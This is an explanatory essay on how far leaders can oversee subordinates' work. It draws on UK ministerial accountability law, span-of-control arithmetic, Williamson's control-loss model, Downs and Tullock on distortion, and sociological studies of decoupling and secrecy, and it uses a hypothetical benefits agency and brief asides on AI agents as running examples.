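# Whether leaders can oversee the work done below them, and what follows for automated decisions and AI agents

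## What it means for a leader to oversee work below

Oversight means knowing enough about what subordinates do, early enough to correct it. The owner of a ten-person workshop can do this by walking around the workshop, but the heads of ministries, armies and large companies cannot, and they are still responsible for thousands of decisions they never see. Sociologists, economists and scholars of government disagree about how much control such leaders have, how they exercise it, and over which kinds of work. The disagreement now extends to software that decides cases officials used to decide, and to AI systems that do work employees used to do.

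A minister might be in charge of a benefits agency with 10,000 caseworkers, who read claims, ask for documents, and grant, reduce or stop payments. If she works 2,000 hours a year and spends all of them on the agency, she has 12 minutes a year for each caseworker. If each caseworker decides 500 claims a year, she has about a second and a half per claim.

Real ministers have less time. Dunstan Hadley writes in Civil Service World that ministers with a marginal seat far from London may be in the office only from Monday afternoon to Thursday lunchtime. Real agencies can also be bigger. Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, told Policy Unstuck that a minister at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is "the boss of 80,000 people". With that many people, the 12 minutes fall to 90 seconds.

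### Knowing, changing and answering

People who call the minister "in charge" may mean that she knows what the caseworkers do, that she can change it, or that she answers for it. Often only some of these are true.

It is easiest to establish whether a leader answers for the work, because law and convention settle that in advance. Under the UK Government's *Ministerial Code* (2025), ministers must account to Parliament for the "policies, decisions and actions of their departments and agencies", whether or not they knew of them. English law reached a similar position in 1943, in the *Carltona* case. An official had requisitioned a factory, and the challengers argued that the Commissioners of Works, who formally held the power, should have decided in person. Lord Greene rejected the argument, writing that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend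 to them", in a passage Lord Kerr quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). An official's decision therefore normally counts in law as the minister's own. The principle can extend to executive agencies, as in a 1996 social security case discussed in Public Law for Everyone's *Bourgass in the Supreme Court* (2015), so a caseworker's refusal of a claim may constitutionally be the minister's refusal.

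This can happen with numbers far below 10,000. In 1990 the Home Office considered 274 mandatory life sentences, and the Court of Appeal later found that it was not irrational for the Home Secretary to leave such cases to junior ministers.

Kamel Bourgass, a prisoner at Whitemoor, spent seven months of 2010 in solitary confinement. The prison rules allowed the governor to segregate him for 72 hours, after which the Secretary of State had to authorise any extension. Instead, prison officers chairing a review board authorised the extensions themselves, and one of them was the manager who had ordered the segregation. The Secretary of State then had to defend their decisions in court. The UK Supreme Court ruled the extensions unlawful in *R (on the application of Bourgass and another) v Secretary of State* (2015). It reasoned that the 72-hour rule protects a prisoner only if officials independent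 of the prison consider the case. It also held that the *Carltona* principle, which lets officials exercise a minister's powers, did not apply, because governors hold an independent office under statute and neither governor nor minister can perform functions that belong to the other.

A leader can also have the power to change work without knowing much about it. The benefits minister can sign a stricter rule for all 10,000 caseworkers without having read a claim. Or she may learn of a wrong decision only after the claimant has lost a home because of it. Economists draw a related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, actual influence over the decision, which often lies with whoever has the information. Oversight requires a leader to have both knowledge of the work and the power to correct it, in time, and the duty to answer for the work doesn't guarantee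 either one.

### Caseworkers, software and AI agents

Economists would call the minister a principal, someone who delegates a task, and the caseworker an agent, someone who carries it out and usually knows more about it. The caseworker has read the file and perhaps met the claimant. Her aims may also differ from the minister's. For example, she may want to finish her cases by Friday, or to treat claimants more generously than the law provides. Scholars of government call her a street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals with citizens directly and decides their cases.

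A worker's discretion is her freedom to choose among actions that the rules allow or that nobody checks. A manual may require her to ask for three documents for every claim, but if no one ever checks whether she did, she has discretion over that too.

An automated decision is one that software makes, or settles in practice, without a person judging the case. A program that stops a payment when two records don't match makes an automated decision. A program that only recommends stopping payments also makes automated decisions, in effect, if an official approves every recommendation without reading it.

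An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases and email, with little direction. If the benefits agency gave one a backlog of claims, the agent might request missing documents, compare them with other records and draft the decisions. It would also be an agent in the economists' sense, because someone had delegated a task to it, and that person would face the minister's problem on a smaller scale.

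### How many subordinates, and how many levels

The minister directs a handful of senior officials, who direct others, and so on down to the caseworkers. Each rank in this chain of command is a level, and each level adds a step that orders and reports must pass through. A supervisor's span of control is the number of subordinates, human or AI, whom that supervisor directs.

Early writers on management advised keeping the span small, mostly from experience. General Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that a human brain works best in charge of three to six others. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to support the advice with arithmetic in a chapter of *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937). He argued that supervisors underestimate their burden by counting only the people under them. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has to deal with each man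 separately and with both as a pair, and Dick behaves differently when Harry is in the room. Tom also has to keep in mind what each thinks of the other.

For *n* subordinates, Graicunas counted:

- *n* direct relationships, one with each person;
- *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships, since Dick's view of Harry and Harry's view of Dick are separate things;
- *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) group relationships, taking every possible group of two or more and counting it once for each member.

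For *n* subordinates, the total number of relationships is *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1). Two subordinates give 6 relationships, four give 44 and five give 100, so adding a fifth more than doubles the total. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

The formula is arithmetically correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Graicunas offered two ways of counting relationships and chose the larger count as "probably safest". The smaller count, which includes each pair and each group only once, gives 21 relationships for four subordinates and 41 for five, slightly fewer than the 44 that the larger count gives for four. A more serious problem is that he assumed a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the larger count's figures for four subordinates. He gave no evidence for this ceiling,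 and without it the formula shows that relationships increase steeply as subordinates are added but does not set a limit on how many a supervisor can have.

The count also includes every possible relationship, whether or not it takes up the supervisor's time. Graicunas partly allowed for this by exempting routine work. He also noted that a British divisional general in the First World War managed six direct subordinates because three of them commanded infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Benefits caseworkers are more like those brigades than like a cabinet, since one claim seldom depends on the next. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974), an article in the Academy of Management Journal, likewise exempts the lowest level of supervision, where supervisors do much of their controlling through output figures for each worker. A more useful measure is how often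 subordinates need the supervisor and for how long. *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"*, a study sold by the RAND Corporation, takes this approach by treating the supervisor as someone serving a queue. A supervisor whose staff each need ten minutes of help a day can direct many more people than one whose staff each need an hour.

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, objected instead that the principles of management contradicted one another. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), he compared them to pairs of proverbs such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". Experts told administrators to keep spans of control narrow, but also to minimise the number of levels a matter must pass through before anyone acts on it. In an organisation of a given size, narrowing the spans adds levels.

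Simon's example was a small health department in which all eleven employees reported to one health officer. Under one set of recommendations, the officer would appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse to free himself from detail. The other set, written for a department that already has those posts, would abolish them because they delay approvals and keep the best-trained staff off the real work. Each set sounds sensible on its own. In a large organisation, Simon added, narrow spans of control produce red tape almost automatically, because two people in different branches must send every shared problem up to their first common superior and wait for an answer to come back down.

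The benefits agency puts numbers on the trade-off. With 10,000 caseworkers at the bottom, one minister at the top and every supervisor filling the permitted span as far as possible, the agency would look like this:

| Largest span allowed | Levels between minister and caseworkers | Managers on those levels | Graicunas's count for a full span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3,335 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 100 |
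| 10 | 3 | 1,110 | 5,210 |
| 22 | 2 | 476 | about 46 million |

Cutting the span from ten to four doubles the number of levels and triples the number of managers. It also creates more points at which orders and reports can go wrong. Economists model this as control loss, the share of a leader's intentions that subordinates do not carry out. The last column gives another reason to doubt Graicunas, since supervisors with ten subordinates are common and few of them can be keeping track of 5,210 relationships.

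Simon was a little unfair to write that advocates of narrow spans had nowhere explained how they arrived at "three, five, even eleven", because Graicunas had offered an explanation, though a poor one, in a volume that Simon cites. Simon's larger point still holds. Span and levels are considerations to weigh against each other case by case, as an architect weighs closet space against a bigger living room, so the minister cannot use a general rule about spans to decide how to arrange her agency.

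### Where leaders' time goes

Ministers leave little evidence of how they spend their hours. When Harriet Harman asked in Parliament how long ministers in the Employment Department worked, Michael Portillo replied that they kept no detailed logs (Hansard, 1995). Chief executives have let researchers study their time more closely.

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School studied 27 CEOs between 2006 and 2018. Their companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How CEOs manage time*. All the CEOs had attended the school's workshop for new CEOs, and Bloomberg Opinion reported in 2018 that their assistants coded their time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks. Moore (2018) reports in *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time Management* that they worked 62.5 hours a week on average.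 In a typical week they had 37 meetings, which took up about 72% of their working time. They spent about 36% of their time reacting to events.

The CEOs mostly met other senior people. Bloomberg Opinion noted that subordinates took up 70% of meeting time, but direct reports and other senior managers accounted for 55%. Citizen Digital's *How successful CEOs manage their time* puts the share of time with low-level managers at about 14%, and with rank-and-file workers at 6%. If the benefits minister worked the same hours, with no holidays, and divided all of them among her caseworkers, each would get less than 20 minutes a year. If she spent 6% of her time with them, each would get about 70 seconds.

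Twenty-seven volunteers from one business school's workshop are weak evidence about leaders in general. Henry Mintzberg's classic study of the late 1960s was even smaller. He followed five chief executives, who worked 40.4 hours a week and spent 48% of their talking time with subordinates. The best data come from *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020). The research team telephoned 1,114 heads of manufacturing firms in six countries, or their assistants, every day for a week and recorded how each executive had spent the time, covering 50 working hours on average.

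An algorithm then placed each executive on a scale from "manager" to "leader". Managers visit plants and meet production staff and suppliers one at a time. Leaders meet fellow top executives and bring several departments together, and are about a ninth as likely to visit plants. Firms whose heads scored one standard deviation closer to the "leader" end had about 7% higher sales for the same labour and capital. Productivity rose only gradually after such a person took over, which counts against the idea that good firms simply attract them. But Bandiera and colleagues warn against telling every chief executive to behave this way, because their estimates suggest that many firms do just as well under a "manager" and that firms do worse when the chief executive's behaviour doesn't suit their needs.

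The finding counts against the intuition that a good boss is often on the shop floor. It does not establish that "leaders" know more about the work, since sales do not measure knowledge. Lack of time also cannot be the whole reason some of them stay away from the shop floor. Half the firms had 300 employees or fewer, and the head of a 300-person firm who works 50 hours a week has more than eight hours a year for each employee.

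In the benefits agency, the minister has no such choice, and the dispute is over what can replace watching. The most pessimistic view is that nothing fully can, because she loses some control at every level between her and the caseworkers. Some sociologists hold that subordinates hide their work from leaders by keeping up rules and reports for show while working differently, a practice they call decoupling. Others think that leaders can steer work they do not watch by shaping subordinates' decisions in advance, as Simon proposed. Another view is that the answer depends on the work, and on whether a superior can observe the effort, the results, both or neither. The newest view is that AI will let leaders see everything, because software can read the files that no minister has time to open.

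## The view that control is lost at every level

The economist Kenneth Boulding told the American Economic Association in a lecture published in 1966 that almost all organisations tend to give their leaders a false picture of what is going on. He thought that the larger and more authoritarian the organisation, the more likely its leaders are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn trace a theory of control back to this remark in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015). If the theory is right, the minister with 10,000 caseworkers would lose some control even if she were brilliant and all her staff were loyal, because her orders and her information pass through other people.

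### Messages that change on the way

The evidence behind the theory comes from experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1920 and 1932. One person heard a story or an argument and repeated it to a second, who repeated that version to a third, and so on. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Descriptions turned into their opposites, events changed places, and conclusions reversed. Bartlett also had eighteen people redraw a picture of an owl, each seeing only the previous person's sketch, and the owl became a recognisable cat.

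The people in the chain were often satisfied with their work. They believed they had passed on everything important and dropped only details, so they had no reason to warn the next person. Researchers have since repeated the exercise many times. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote a 2014 paper by Henry Roediger and colleagues, who found that virtually every such experiment matched Bartlett's findings and that longer chains produced more errors.

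Something similar can happen in the benefits agency without anyone meaning harm. Suppose the minister wants caseworkers to stop asking claimants for documents that the agency already holds. Her director writes that staff should avoid duplicate requests where possible. A regional manager who worries about fraud turns this into a reminder to check the file before requesting documents. Caseworkers take this as one more check to carry out, and claimants wait longer.

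### Williamson's model

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Oliver Williamson (1967) turned this idea into a formula. He used α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate fulfils. If α is 0.9, the minister's immediate subordinates carry out 90% of what she wants, and their own subordinates carry out 90% of that, or 81% of what she wants. An organisation with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links between them, so the front line carries out a share α^(*n*−1) of what she wants. The control loss is the rest, 1 − α^(*n*−1).

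For the benefits agency, with its 10,000 caseworkers, the formula gives:

| Largest span allowed | Links | Intentions carried out if α = 0.90 | Intentions carried out if α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 53% | 74% |
| 10 | 4 | 66% | 81% |
| 22 | 3 | 73% | 86% |

The table seems to favour wide spans, but it holds α constant, even though a supervisor with 22 subordinates has less time to explain things to each of them. Cutting the span from ten to five would preserve more of the minister's intentions if the extra attention raised α from 0.90 to more than about 0.93. Williamson extended the model to let α fall as the span widens, using the formula α = exp(−*ks*²), where *s* is the span and *k* a constant. If that formula gives 0.90 for a span of ten, it gives 0.97 for a span of five, and the agency with spans of five then keeps 85% of the minister's intentions, compared with 66% for the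 agency with spans of ten. But Mookherjee (2009) warns in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a review of the economic literature, that Williamson's results on spans seem to depend on this formula. The model therefore restates Simon's dilemma about spans and levels in numbers, but resolving it requires knowing how α changes with the span.

Williamson held that control loss occurs even when subordinates share their superior's aims exactly, for two reasons. First, information is retold once more at each added level. Second, a leader who is already fully occupied can learn about new parts of the organisation only by giving up detail about the old ones, so if the minister takes over a second agency, she will know less about the first.

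Williamson then added money to the model, to find out how large a firm should grow. He assumed that a firm with *s*^(*n*−1) front-line workers produces only (α*s*)^(*n*−1) units of output, because control loss wastes the rest. Net revenue is then

*P*(α*s*)^(*n*−1) − *w*₀*s*ⁿ/(*s* − β) − *r*(α*s*)^(*n*−1)

where *P* is the price of a unit, *r* is the cost of materials and other non-wage inputs per unit, *w*₀ is a front-line worker's wage, and β is the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below. The middle term is approximately the wage bill for the whole firm, managers included.

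Adding a level multiplies the workforce and the wage bill by about *s*, but output only by α*s*. Each worker costs about as much as before but produces less of what the owner wants. Suppose a worker who did exactly what the owner intended would produce £100 of output a day, after the cost of materials, and earns £60. Suppose also that each manager supervises ten people (*s* = 10) and earns one and a half times as much as they do, and that α is 0.9.

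| Front-line workers | Output per worker | Pay per worker, including managers | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £90.00 | £69.00 | £210 |
| 100 | £81.00 | £70.35 | about £1,070 |
| 1,000 | £72.90 | £70.55 | about £2,350 |
| 10,000 | £65.61 | £70.58 | a loss of about £49,700 |

The best size is 1,000 workers. In general, the best number of levels is

*n** = 1 + (1/ln α) × [ln(*w*₀/*P*) + ln(*s*/(*s* − β)) + ln(ln *s*/ln(α*s*))]

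with *P* now standing for the price after materials. In the example this comes to 3.9, and a firm with four levels has 1,000 workers at the bottom. This would answer a question that the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937, which was why one big firm does not carry on all production.

However, a small change in α moves the limit a great deal. If α were 0.95 in the same example, the best firm would have a million workers. So the model gives a reason to expect some limit whenever α is below 1, but no one can use it to judge whether a particular firm is too big without measuring α very precisely. Mookherjee points out that Williamson took α as given and did not explain where the losses come from.

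A fixed best size also fits badly with how economies grow. *Diseconomies of Scale*, a 2006 paper by Canbäck and colleagues, notes that if each industry had one best firm size, a growing economy would need more firms. In practice, growing demand mostly changes the size of firms instead. Williamson's model can accommodate this if better communications have raised α over time, but that claim needs its own evidence.

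The profit calculation does not apply to the benefits agency, because the agency sells nothing. The minister has to serve every claimant, so she cannot stop at 1,000 caseworkers if the work needs 10,000, however much of what she intends is lost before it reaches them.

### When subordinates want something else

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, described a process he called "whispering down the lane". According to Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson's review of his book *Bureaucracy* for Econlib, errors in this process grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. This agrees with Bartlett, but Tullock thought that officials also distort messages on purpose. He reasoned that officials want promotion and their superiors can rarely measure their work directly, so they have good reason to say what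 their superiors would like to hear.

*Long Review*, an essay on Tullock's later book *Economic Hierarchies*, quotes several of his examples. A mid-ranking embassy officer may want to organise "an apparatus of propaganda" that sends his superior biased good news about his own work. Tullock recalled that General Taylor, while commanding the Eighth Army in Korea, took little interest in his army and a great deal in the Pentagon. His main concern was to prevent anything that would earn him a bad report there. In a small office where Tullock worked, the other secretaries were outraged at a supervisor who reported an efficient secretary for arriving late. Staff who punish informers in this way remove one of the few ways a leader might learn what the official reports leave out.

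Deliberate distortion of this kind is worse for a leader than honest error. If ten regional managers honestly misjudge their backlogs, some will guess too high and others too low, and the national total may be roughly right. If all ten understate their backlogs to look good, the errors add up and the total is too low.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe a case one of them came across in the 1980s. The United Nations had sent expensive foreign experts to Sierra Leone for a soil survey, but the local government didn't supply the transport it was supposed to. After a few months of desk work the experts had nothing to do, and two or three years later they were still there. Someone in the hierarchy had evidently decided not to tell his superior. The budget was probably in order, since the project was spending its money as planned. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how a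 leader could receive accurate accounts of spending and learn nothing about the work.

Anthony Downs, another economist, made distortion part of a general theory of government agencies. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) argued that officials distort the information they pass up and the orders they pass down to benefit themselves, their section or a policy they care about. He thought that in an agency with many levels, leaders may receive an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions, and staff at the bottom may spend much of their time on activities unrelated to the leaders' goals.

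He condensed the theory into laws, which he set out at length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Four of them concern control:

- Nobody can fully control a large organisation.
- The larger an organisation becomes, the weaker is the control of those at the top.
- The harder leaders try to control their subordinates, the harder subordinates try to evade that control.
- Any attempt to control one large organisation tends to create another.

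The last two describe what might happen if the minister tried to fix the problem. She could require caseworkers to record a reason for every refusal, and they might start pasting in a standard one. She could then set up an inspectorate to read the reasons, but the inspectors would have managers, targets and reports of their own, and she would have to control them too. Downs's examples of such second organisations were the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office, which watched over other parts of the US government.

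Downs offered these laws as hypotheses and did not estimate how strong the effects are. Tighter control is still worth having if it provokes only a little evasion, and only field tests of monitoring can settle how much it provokes. Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, disputed the idea that leaders and subordinates compete for a fixed amount of control. A caseworker can gain influence over how the agency works without taking it from the minister, and may then be more willing to tell her what is going wrong.

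Downs and Tullock also thought leaders could do something about the loss of control. Downs defended channels that look wasteful, such as duplicate reports and ways around middle managers, because they let leaders check how much the official channel distorts information. According to the Econlib review, Tullock listed four responses to the limits of supervision: leaders can keep to areas where supervision is easy, give staff routine tasks, check their work at random and without warning, or accept that staff will have some autonomy. He also advised against giving an agency tasks that need more coordination than a hierarchy of the necessary size can supply.

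### Whether the losses multiply

Williamson's result depends on losses compounding from one level to the next. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the chain, and that effective monitoring could keep them in check, so that organisations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call the first claim illogical, because a manager can garble only the part of a message that reached him intact. They reject the second because no monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original.

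They are right about the first point if the message is an instruction that people either pass on or drop. But four losses of 10% come to 40% if they are added and 34% if they compound, so the difference is small and counts against Marris and Mueller's argument. Errors in figures can partly cancel out, because one manager may overstate a number and the next understate it. If such errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical error after four links is twice that after one.

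Their second objection is weaker. A check does not have to improve on the original to stop losses from multiplying. It only has to compare a late copy with the original instead of with the copy before it. The eighteen people who drew the owl saw only the previous sketch, and they would probably have produced a better owl if they could have looked at the first one. A minister can publish the full text of a new rule so that every caseworker reads the same words, and she can pull fifty claims at random and read them herself. Caseworkers may still misread the rule, but they will not also inherit the misreadings of three managers above them. (Some writers expect copies of a single AI system to avoid even this kind of loss.)

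How much control is lost also depends on what a leader tries to transmit. Ouchi (1978), in *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, tested for control loss with 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Control based on watching staff behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, while control based on measuring output passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Using a single α for a whole organisation therefore obscures a large difference between kinds of control. Ouchi's further analysis suggested that local conditions determine how closely managers watch behaviour, so some of the apparent loss may be managers adapting sensibly to their departments' work.

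### Checks that nobody can predict

Calvo and Wellisz (1978) challenged Williamson more seriously in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*. They set aside garbled messages and asked whether laziness alone would limit a firm's size. In their model, as Mookherjee sets it out, supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates. The firm pays a subordinate for the full week unless a supervisor checks him and finds that he worked only part of it, in which case it pays him only for that part. People dislike effort, so they work harder when a check is more likely.

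The outcome depends on whether staff know when the checks will come. A supervisor with ten subordinates can watch each of them for a tenth of the week. If they can see her coming, they work only during that tenth, so the ten together do one person's work. Supervisors also work only when their own superiors are watching, so the hours the owner can spend watching limit how much work the whole firm does and how far it can grow.

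Calvo and Wellisz found that if checks are unpredictable, the number of levels in the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size. An owner who can profitably run ten workers with random checks can instead hire ten supervisors, each overseeing ten workers. If she pays the supervisors the same as she would have paid the workers and checks them just as often, they will put the same effort into supervising. The incentives are the same at every level, so she can keep adding levels of supervisors. Her profit grows without limit, as long as employing the first ten workers was more profitable than doing the work herself.

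Williamson's multiplication no longer applies because a supervisor's idleness does damage only by making checks on her subordinates less likely. If everyone from the directors to the caseworkers works 90% of the week, the caseworkers do 90% of a full week's work, whereas Williamson's formula would give 66%. The economist Yingyi Qian restored the limit in 1994 by again multiplying the efforts of all the levels together. But Mookherjee objects that Qian did not explain why a supervisor's effort should affect output except through the people she supervises.

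Scholars dispute whether Calvo and Wellisz's result holds. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn write that it needs "brave additional assumptions" and that Antonio Camacho and William White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee, writing almost three decades later, still presents the proof as sound and reports that the result holds under several changes meant to make it more realistic. In one version, the owner judges supervisors by their workers' output. In another, supervisors with overlapping areas check each other's reports.

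Even if the proof is correct, it covers less than Williamson's argument did. It assumes that everyone knows what to do and only needs to be made to do it. Random checks might keep the minister's caseworkers busy all week applying a rule they have misunderstood. It also assumes that supervisors report honestly what they find. Jean Tirole, another economist who later won the Nobel prize, showed in 1986 what can happen when they don't. In his model, a worker can bribe the supervisor to suppress evidence that the job was easy, so that the worker keeps a bonus meant for extra effort. The owner can prevent this by rewarding supervisors who disclose such evidence and by reducing the bonus, but doing so usually lowers both profit and effort. According to Mookherjee, economists still have no workable model that derives the size of firms from this kind of collusion.

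### Whether every organisation ends up out of control

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make a stronger claim than Williamson did. They argue that the head of every organisation, whatever its size, will eventually lack the information to work out what is wrong, and that the organisation will never recover. They support this with a computer simulation of one superior and one subordinate. Both are honest, and the superior is so intelligent that only a lack of information limits the quality of her orders.

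The superior starts with perfect information. She gives orders and asks questions, and a little random noise garbles both. The subordinate answers the questions as he understands them, and noise garbles his answers too. The superior bases her next orders and questions on what she has heard, so the less she knows, the worse her questions and the less useful the answers. In every round she also receives a little information, such as routine accounts, that does not depend on her asking the right question.

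In the first version of the model, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions. Control went up and down but never collapsed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn thought this unrealistic, so they raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, which makes distortion grow faster than ignorance. Control then collapsed suddenly and permanently, at unpredictable times, in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods each. It also collapsed in the other two when they ran longer.

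The result changes because the exponent of 1.2 widens gaps in the superior's information. In the first version, a superior who has 98% of the information she needs gets an answer that is 98% adequate, before noise. With the exponent, the answer is only 97.6% adequate, so a gap of 2 percentage points grows to 2.4, and it grows again in the next round. In the printed program, the extra information restores 0.3 points per round, which is enough to close a gap smaller than about 1.5 points, but a larger gap grows faster than the extra information can close it. Eventually a run of bad luck pushes the gap past 1.5 points, and after that the superior's knowledge declines.

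The claim that collapse is inevitable is therefore much weaker than it sounds. The collapse comes from the exponent, combined with a fixed supply of extra information. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say it happens because human communication is never perfect, but communication was imperfect in the first version of their model too, and nothing collapsed. A real superior who noticed that her orders were going wrong could visit the office or call in auditors, and so get more information when she most needed it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that such measures only postpone the collapse, but they do not model a superior who reacts in this way.

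Some evidence for the exponent comes from Bartlett and later psychologists, who found that people distort material more when it makes less sense to them. That supports an exponent above 1 when strangers retell a story in a chain, but it does not establish one for two colleagues who talk every week and can ask each other what they meant. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also changed the model after the first version failed to produce a collapse, so the collapse in the second version is poor evidence that real organisations collapse. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing and that nobody can directly refute an undated prediction about the long run.

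Their own examples fit a more modest claim, that leaders can lose control of some things while keeping control of others. Before the explosion at its Texas refinery and the Deepwater Horizon disaster, they write, BP's managers knew how much the company was spending and where it made its profits, but not how dangerous its operations were. BP had lost control of safety but not of money, and it survived, though they say it narrowly escaped bankruptcy. The minister could be in the same position if she knew exactly how much her agency paid out but not how many of its refusals were wrong.

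## The view that organisations hide their work from the top

Even if every message between the benefits minister and her caseworkers arrived word for word, she might still not know how many refusals were wrong, because nobody recorded it or because the people who knew had reasons to keep quiet. Sociologists have looked for the causes of this ignorance in how organisations divide work, write rules and guard information. Many studied a single factory, firm or agency closely, so their accounts are more detailed than the economists' models but harder to generalise from.

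### Officials who know more than their minister

In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. (His wife Marianne published the text in 1921/22, after his death, according to Sager and Rosser's 2021 *Weberian Bureaucracy*.) Weber thought this was true whether the officials served a king, a president, a parliament or the voters. For example, a new benefits minister may have run the transport department last year, while her senior officials have spent their careers on benefits law.

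Weber thought that officials widen this gap by keeping secrets. Diplomats and generals need some secrecy to do their jobs, but he saw officials fanatically defending secrecy that their work didn't require. They especially resisted parliamentary investigations, because a badly informed parliament has little power over them.

Weber gives the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom, treating them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber argued that an absolute monarch is in some ways weaker than a constitutional one, because he learns what is happening only from his officials, while a constitutional king also hears public criticism. By the same reasoning, hostile newspapers and opposition MPs may help the benefits minister control her agency, even when they embarrass her.

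Rulers also found ways around their officials. Some set up councils in which experts had to defend their advice in front of other experts, but these were slow, and rulers tended to abandon them once they needed quick decisions. In Persia, telegraph officials had orders to bypass the local authorities and report provincial events directly to the Shah, an arrangement similar to the duplicate channels Downs later recommended.

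Weber described a bureaucracy as a powerful instrument for whoever controls it, and noted that a monarch can replace uncooperative officials with others who are waiting for promotion. He did not conclude that officials always get their way, and he left open whether their power was growing. His examples, such as one king's failed decrees, illustrate his argument but cannot show how often officials ignore a minister's orders.

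### Rules that nobody enforces

Workers far below the senior officials can keep secrets too, sometimes with their managers' help. The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied a gypsum plant between 1948 and 1951 and published the results as *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954). Workers and managers ignored the plant's no-smoking rule, which the fire insurers wanted. When an insurance inspector was due, managers warned the workers, who put out their cigarettes until he had gone.

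Gouldner called this pattern "mock bureaucracy". He also found rules that both managers and workers supported, such as those on safety, and others that managers enforced against workers' resistance. All these rules look alike on paper, so a head office that has only the rule book and the inspector's report cannot tell which ones people follow.

Enforcing every rule can also do harm. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* recounts how senior management replaced the plant's lenient manager, whom Gouldner called "Old Doug", with the strict and insecure "Vincent Peele" to raise production. Old Doug had let small offences pass, and the workers had responded with cooperation and loyalty. Peele's strictness soured relations in the plant. A minister who orders her managers to enforce every rule could lose goodwill that the agency depends on.

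The French sociologist Michel Crozier found a more deliberate kind of secrecy in France's state tobacco monopoly, which he described in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* in the 1960s. Rules determined almost everything in its factories, including who did which job, but they could not determine when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so production workers depended on them and supervisors could not judge their work. The maintenance workers protected their position by not explaining what they did, and blueprints and repair instructions disappeared from the factories.

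Crozier concluded that power goes to whoever controls an uncertainty that matters to other people. This gives experts a reason to keep their knowledge out of the files, and the reason gets stronger as rules remove other uncertainties. If only one team in the benefits agency understands why the payment system sometimes fails, documenting the system would make that team easier to overrule and replace.

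### Trust in place of inspection

At the gypsum plant and in the tobacco factories, people hid their work from someone who might have wanted to see it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that leaders and outsiders often prefer not to look. They wanted to explain why organisations keep elaborate rules, departments and plans even though researchers repeatedly find staff working in other ways.

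Their explanation was that these structures win outside support. Governments, courts and parents expect a school to have certified teachers and an approved curriculum, so a school that has them gets money and trust. But the curriculum may suit the pupils badly, and if the head inspected every lesson closely, she would mainly produce a public record of the mismatch. Organisations in this position therefore keep the official structure for show and decouple it from the actual work.

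Meyer and Rowan described how organisations hide their work from the top. Managers leave the work to professionals and state its goals vaguely. They collect figures that are of little use for judging results, so that a hospital counts the patients it treats and tries to ignore how many it cures. Inspections become ceremonies. Everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith, so a serious inspection is an insult because it implies that someone may not be. Parliament and the public often accept this.

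The alternatives look worse to the people in charge. Admitting that the official structure does not fit the work would damage the organisation's standing, and promising to reform it would concede that the present arrangements are wrong. The benefits minister might face this choice over an audit of 1,000 refusals. She would learn what she needs to know from the audit, but it could also give her opponents a headline, which a figure for claims decided on time would not.

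Decoupling need not be fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that trusted staff often work hard to make things turn out well, and that trusting them may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts when the official rules don't fit the job. They also expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find results hard to judge. Buyers and regulators can inspect and discredit a car, but not a high school graduate. The article supports its six propositions with examples but does not test them, so it explains why leaders might accept ignorance but does not establish how many do.

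### Managers who would rather not know

Robert Jackall found managers who benefited personally from not knowing the details of the work below them. He interviewed managers at every level of two industrial firms and a large public relations agency, according to MBA Depot's *Moral Mazes*. Managers there left details to their subordinates and took credit for the results. Each manager used his subordinates' targets to make a commitment to his own boss, who therefore saw the promised profit but not how anyone planned to earn it.

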